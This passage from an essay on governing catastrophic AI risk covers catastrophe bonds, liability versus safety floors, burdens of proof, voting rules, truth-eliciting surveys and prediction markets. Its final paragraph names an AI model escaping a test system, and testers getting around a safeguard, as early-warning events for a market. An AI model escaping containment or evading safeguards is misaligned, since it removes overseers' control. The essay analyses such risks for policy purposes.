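The buyers of the bonds may also be too optimistic. Investors who think the risk is low will accept the lowest payments, so a small issue could sell entirely to the most optimistic of them. The article argues that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. But a successful sale would be weaker evidence that the risk was low. Investors would be slow to discover their mistakes, since even a 2 percent yearly risk leaves an 82 percent chance of ten years without a loss.

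Investors may want extra compensation because an AI catastrophe would probably also make their technology shares fall, whereas hurricanes rarely affect the stock market much. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, according to the article.

The conditions for the bonds to pay out also affect safety. Waiting for a court to decide who was responsible would be accurate but slow. Paying automatically after a measurable event would be faster, but someone would have to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The bonds could instead pay when losses across the industry passed a certain level. That would avoid disputes about who caused the losses, but each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents.

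The article proposes rewarding careful developers by making their payments to investors depend on an independent safety index, which it compares to a credit rating. If developers could choose who scored their safety, as banks chose their rating agencies, they could pick whoever gave them a good score and pay investors less for the same risk.

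## Safety floors, votes and truthful elicitation

A developer that has to buy insurance can still look for the insurer or safety rater with the lowest risk estimate. A government has more direct ways to stop the lowest estimate from deciding the outcome. It can set a safety floor, a precaution that every developer must take whatever it thinks of the risk. It can also let a group decide, or charge each developer a fee that depends on other people's estimates.

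### Liability and uniform standards

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when a standard does better than the threat of damages. In the model, a company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x) × h

Under liability, if victims sue with probability q and the company has assets of y, it minimizes

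x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

and spends too little whenever it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay in full. Up to the limit of its assets, though, a more dangerous company still spends more, because it knows its own h. A regulator can force companies to spend enough, but it can't see each company's h, so it has to set one standard for all. The best single standard suits the average company. It makes safer companies spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

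In Shavell's numerical example, the harm an accident would cause is spread evenly across companies from $10,000 to $100,000, and each extra dollar of care cuts the chance of an accident by about 10 percent. Ideal spending on care ranges from $69 for the least dangerous company to $92 for the most dangerous, and the best uniform standard is about $86.

| Companies' assets and chance of being sued | Better method if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
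| --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86 |

In the first two rows, a standard combined with liability works better than either alone. The standard can be lower than $86 because liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. In the third row, liability is too weak to add anything. A developer that could cause a catastrophe costing many times its assets resembles the companies in that row.

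Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each method costs to run. Liability costs less to run because courts act only after someone is hurt, while regulators have to check compliance all the time. Shavell concludes that direct constraints are appropriate for serious hazards to health or the environment.

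### Why a floor binds the optimist most

The companies in the basic model know how dangerous they are. In an extension, the regulator knows the size of an additional harm, while the companies can only guess and assume it is $10,000. If the companies have assets of $80,000 and there is a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best safety floor is zero when there is no additional harm, $70 when the harm is $10,000, and $81 when it is $20,000.

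The companies in Shavell's model all make the same mistake, but his formula also shows what happens when their estimates differ. Suppose five companies run identical plants where an accident would cause $55,000 of harm, and the company responsible would have to pay for all of it. Their estimates of the harm range from a tenth of the true figure to ten times as much.

| Company's estimate of the harm | Spending under liability | Chance of an accident | Extra spending with an $86 floor |
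| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the truth | $63 | 1 in 550 | $23 |
| A third of the truth | $75 | 1 in 1,830 | $11 |
| Correct | $86 | 1 in 5,500 | None |
| Three times the truth | $97 | 1 in 16,500 | None |
| Ten times the truth | $109 | 1 in 55,000 | None |

The floor changes nothing for the three companies that already meet it. The most optimistic company has to spend another $23, which cuts its expected harm from $100 to $10. It will probably regard the rule as a waste of money, because it had estimated its expected harm at only $10 before the extra spending. The regulator doesn't have to identify the most optimistic company or change its mind. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued for required precautions on these grounds.

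A floor depends on the regulator's estimate, which may also be wrong. If the regulator underestimates the harm tenfold, it sets the floor at $63 and no company has to change. If it overestimates the harm tenfold, it sets the floor at $109 and every company spends that much. The average cost per company, counting both care and expected harm, is $115 with no floor, $100 with the correct floor and $110 with the excessive one, so even the excessive floor is slightly better than none.

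That result depends on care being cheap. In Shavell's example, a tenfold error about the harm changes spending by only $23, and every company stays in business. If a floor keeps a valuable medicine or AI model off the market, society loses everything the product would have contributed. A uniform floor also spreads a regulator's mistake to every company: if it requires the wrong precaution, no company has a reason to discover the right one unless it can still be sued.

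Lawyers and economists disagree about whether a company that meets the floor should still be open to lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make errors and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity. In some situations they would let compliance with a safety standard rule out liability, and in others only reduce the penalty. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of such shields for AI developers, because a shielded company has less reason to do more than the rules require. In the five-company example, the two most cautious companies could then cut their spending to the floor of $86.

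### A power to block training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a floor of this kind for AI in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Pacing the frontier would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

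Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Restraint is weak under the unilateralist's curse because a voluntary delay slows only the company whose leaders are worried. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Amodei as saying that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies.

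Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. An earlier draft bill was meant to have the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described this aim in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The Frontier Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

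Suppose the legal limit is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and an official estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The table compares three standards of proof for a model ten times more dangerous than the limit and one ten times safer.

| Rule | Dangerous model (1 in 100) goes ahead | Safe model (1 in 10,000) is stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government must show the risk is over the limit, with a tenfold margin | 50% | 2% |
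| The estimate decides, with no margin | 16% | 16% |
| Developer must show the risk is under the limit, with a tenfold margin | 2% | 50% |

With evidence this poor, the burden of proof matters more than the limit. Congress could set a strict limit and still let half of the dangerous models through by requiring the government to prove that a model exceeds it.

The proposal could also end up relying on the developer's own estimate again. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. The major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. A capability threshold is harder to dispute than a risk estimate because an outsider can repeat the test, but someone still has to decide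 which tests count and how much safety improvement is enough.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that compliance is a fixed cost, which a big laboratory with a single family of models can afford but which doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, a $20 million testing programme would be a small expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business.

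Exempting models below a size threshold would address much of this. But safety advocates also worry about some small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, so the exemption could leave some dangerous models uncovered. It would also let the most optimistic developers avoid the rules by building small models.

Anthropic says it has already begun to follow the framework voluntarily. That fits the theory that it wants to raise its rivals' costs, since a rule costs little to a company that already follows it. It also fits Amodei's explanation that the company wants to show the precautions are practical. Other critics consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Whether the final thresholds ever stopped Anthropic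 from training a model it wanted to train would be a better sign than anyone's motives.

Driving out small competitors would reduce selection bias, but going from ten independent estimators to five cuts the error in the lowest estimate by only about a quarter. Regulatory capture can also lower the safety floor if the regulator comes to depend on the companies for its staff and information. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a reason to keep liability alongside regulation, because companies would find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency. Amodei also opposes weakening liability and would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

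### Five parties and one decision

A group can also keep the lowest risk estimate from deciding the outcome, even if no regulator knows the right level of care. In the model of the unilateralist's curse described earlier, suppose there are five parties whose errors are independent. Each misjudges a release 16 percent of the time, whether it is harmful (worth −1) or beneficial (worth +1).

| Rule | Harmful release approved | Beneficial release refused |
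| --- | --- | --- |
| Any party may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any party may release, but a sixth party can block it | 9% | 16% |
| One party decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote, or median estimate above zero | 3% | 3% |
| Average estimate above zero | 1% | 1% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote and the median always give the same answer here, because the median of five estimates is above zero exactly when at least three of them are. The median also gives a number that a regulator could use to set a fee or an amount of compulsory insurance. The average does better than either when everyone is honest, because it uses the size of each estimate. But a single party can shift the average as far as it likes by exaggerating, while one exaggerated estimate can move the median only as far as a neighbouring estimate.

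The sixth party in the second row could be a government with the power to block a release. Even if its judgement is no better than a developer's, its veto cuts harmful approvals from 58 to 9 percent, but also blocks one beneficial release in six. A majority vote would approve fewer harmful releases and block fewer beneficial ones than the veto.

The best rule also depends on the stakes. When harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common, requiring four votes is better than requiring three if a wrong approval does more than about 5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if a wrong approval does more than about 150 times as much harm. So a group that fears a catastrophe may not need to give every member a veto.

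Shared errors weaken all these rules. If the five parties share half of their error variance, a majority approves a harmful release about 11 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. If they share nine tenths, the rate rises to about 15 percent, hardly better than relying on a single vote.

Having AI developers vote would also be a problem, because each knows much more about its own model than about the others' and gains if a rival has to wait. A developer might vote against every model except its own, or trade votes with the others so that all the models pass. Independent experts would have less to gain, but they would need access to the companies' evidence.

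### The principle of conformity

Parties can act as if they had voted even when no law requires it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. The principle also applies to blocking, so group members who hold a veto should use it less readily.

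"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes three ways to follow its principle. The parties can pool their evidence and arguments before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can adjust its own estimate for what the others' restraint implies. Or a party can defer, for instance by doing what a majority would choose or what a legitimate institution has decided, while still believing that the others are wrong. Deferring requires the least reasoning, but a party that defers must be more willing than under the other two methods to stand by while others make what it considers a mistake.

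The main objection, familiar from *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that the lone dissenter is sometimes right. Suppose four of the five developers rely on the same test, which misses a danger, and the fifth has found the flaw. A vote would approve the release, and if the fifth developer deferred completely, it might not even mention the flaw.

Deference can also make the vote less reliable. If four parties adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first, the group approves a harmful release 16 percent of the time, the same rate as a single party, instead of 3 percent. The parties can avoid this by writing down their estimates separately, then comparing evidence, and deferring only over what to do. The fifth developer would then have to accept the result of the vote, but it would show the others the flaw before they voted.

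### Rewarding honest estimates

Votes and medians work only if people report what they believe, and paying them for accuracy doesn't help when nobody can measure the true risk. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for questions whose answers nobody can check.

Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. A respondent who chooses answer k receives

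score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ x̄ⱼ × log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ is the share of respondents who chose an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is the respondent's own prediction. The first part is the information score, which is positive if the chosen answer is more common than predicted. The second part, summed over all possible answers j, is zero when the respondent predicted the shares exactly and negative otherwise. Prelec's general formula can give the second part a different weight. With equal weights, as here, all the scores add up to zero.

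Suppose a government asks 100 experts whether a type of AI model has more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts initially consider yes and no equally likely. They also know that about 40 of them will have seen worrying evidence if the answer is yes, but only about 10 if it is no.

An expert who has seen such evidence thinks the danger is 80 percent likely to be real, answers yes, and predicts that 34 percent of experts will answer yes (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). An expert who has seen none thinks it is 40 percent likely to be real, answers no, and predicts 22 percent. If the danger is real and everyone is honest, 40 percent of experts answer yes, while the geometric mean of their predictions is 26 percent.

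| Answer | Share of experts | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 40% | +0.42 | −0.01 | +0.42 |
| No | 60% | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

A majority vote would have concluded that the model was safe. The surprisingly common answer is yes, which is correct.

A worried expert doesn't know beforehand that the danger is real, but still does best by being honest. The expert's expected information score is +0.17 for answering yes and −0.12 for answering no, because the evidence that worries the expert also suggests that more colleagues will be worried than the group as a whole predicts. Experts without that evidence expect to score higher by answering no.

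This reasoning requires a large group with similar starting beliefs, in which most people answer honestly. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect a higher score by lying while the others tell the truth.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but comes from much easier questions. In 2013 Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. Participants who were paid according to their scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented ones, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research practices. Among those told that their scores would determine a donation to charity, 1.7 percent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. Participants in both studies knew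 the true answers and only had to be willing to give them, whereas experts on catastrophes don't know the answer, and a developer could have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

### A fee set by a survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes using this method to price catastrophes too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey, perhaps yearly, would supply the probabilities. The great majority of respondents would be independent experts, but developers would have to take part too, because they have private information about the risks.

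By contrast, the fees for the US government's indemnity to nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum power. Trout notes that this gave operators no reason to take more care once a plant existed. If a disaster destroyed the government along with everyone else, no indemnity would be paid, so the fee for covering it would just be a tax on risk.

Suppose the experts' average estimate for a training run is a 1 in 500 chance of a $200 billion disaster, which makes the fee $400 million. If the developer is one of 100 respondents whose answers are averaged, it can save $4 million by answering zero instead of 1 in 500. In the worked example, an honest answer scored about 0.3 points more than a lie, so the government would have to pay more than $13 million a point to outweigh that saving. Trout suggests either raising the payments dramatically or leaving a developer's answer out when calculating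 its own fee. Leaving it out removes the temptation without raising the payments, and the developer's optimism no longer affects its fee.

But a developer's answer still affects its rivals' fees. If one developer says 1 in 50 when it believes 1 in 500, and everyone else says 1 in 500, each rival's fee rises by about $36 million. Trout treats this rivalry as an advantage because it makes colluding on low answers harder. The rivalry also gives developers a reason to overstate the danger. Using the median would remove most of that reason, because one extreme answer would barely move it.

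If five developers in a panel of 100 colluded by all answering zero, each would save about $16 million. In a panel of ten, the same five would each save about $178 million. The scoring can't prevent collusion by the whole panel, because if everyone answers no and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero, which is also the average score when everyone is honest. Trout would heavily fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. Participants also couldn't run their own surveys just beforehand, because the method depends on people predicting one another's answers from their own evidence.

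**Conflicts of interest.** Independent experts may still want consulting work or jobs from the developers, which could favour lower estimates. Trout also recommends spending some of the fees on safety research, so an expert who hoped to receive that money would gain from a higher estimate. Trout would match developers' contributions to research projects by a formula that favours projects with many contributors. If four developers each gave $1 million, a project would receive $16 million in total, while a single gift of $4 million would receive no matching money. This leaves the choice of projects largely to the developers, but researchers would still gain from a larger fund.

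The score doesn't check answers against real outcomes, so it can't detect an error that all the experts share. If they all overlook the same way a disaster could happen, they can answer honestly, earn respectable scores and still set a fee that is far too low. The method does prevent a developer from choosing the lowest estimate.

**Small panels.** If the danger is real, "yes" is almost certain to be surprisingly common among 100 experts. With five experts, there is a 34 percent chance that at most one has seen the evidence, and "yes" would then earn a negative score even though it was correct. Few people know enough about the most advanced AI models to serve on a large panel, and adding people who know little would mainly add guesses.

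The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. In Trout's example, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If the questions were no more specific than that, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large training runs, much as nuclear operators paid by size. To reward better safeguards, the experts would need to judge each developer separately and see enough of its private evidence to do so.

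Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. A useful experiment would give participants imperfect evidence about a risk whose true level only the organizers know, let some participants profit from a low estimate, and vary the number who share the same misleading evidence.

### Why prediction markets struggle with catastrophes

A prediction market pays people for being right rather than for giving surprisingly common answers. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the price estimates the event's probability. This works reasonably well for elections, because they happen on a known date and the traders who were right collect their money.

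Traders have little reason to correct the price of a contract on a rare event. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within a year costs 3 cents, but a trader thinks the catastrophe is practically impossible. The trader can sell the contract for 3 cents, but has to set aside 97 cents in case it pays out. If that money earns no interest, the trader makes about 3 percent in a year, less than a safe bond yielding 4 percent. The price could therefore stay at 3 cents even if every trader believed the true chance was 1 in 10,000.

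An event that would prevent payment pushes the price in the other direction. A contract on human extinction is worthless to a buyer, however likely extinction is, because no buyer could ever collect. For a less complete disaster, the contract's value is roughly

chance of the catastrophe × chance that the buyer gets paid if it happens

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, but nine out of ten such catastrophes would destroy the exchange or make its money worthless, a contract that pays $1 if one occurs is worth a tenth of a cent. An observer who read the risk directly from the price would put it at 1 in 1,000. A higher payout wouldn't correct this estimate, because buyers would still receive nothing of value in those nine cases.

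The optimist can get around this by paying the pessimist first. In a 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hadn't ended by 2030. This is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. It's hard to infer a probability from that rate, because a borrower might accept it for reasons unrelated to the end of the world. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay.

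A developer with a large stake in a reassuring price could sell contracts to keep it low. In a small market this would be cheap, and if the catastrophe happened, the developer might be bankrupt anyway. Someone able to cause a disaster could buy contracts and profit from it.

Markets do better with frequent events that give early warning of a catastrophe, such as an AI model escaping from a test system within six months, or outside testers finding a way around a particular safeguard. Traders could collect their winnings, and it would soon be clear from their records who had judged well. The market couldn't settle how often such events lead to something much worse, so a regulator would still need to estimate that.
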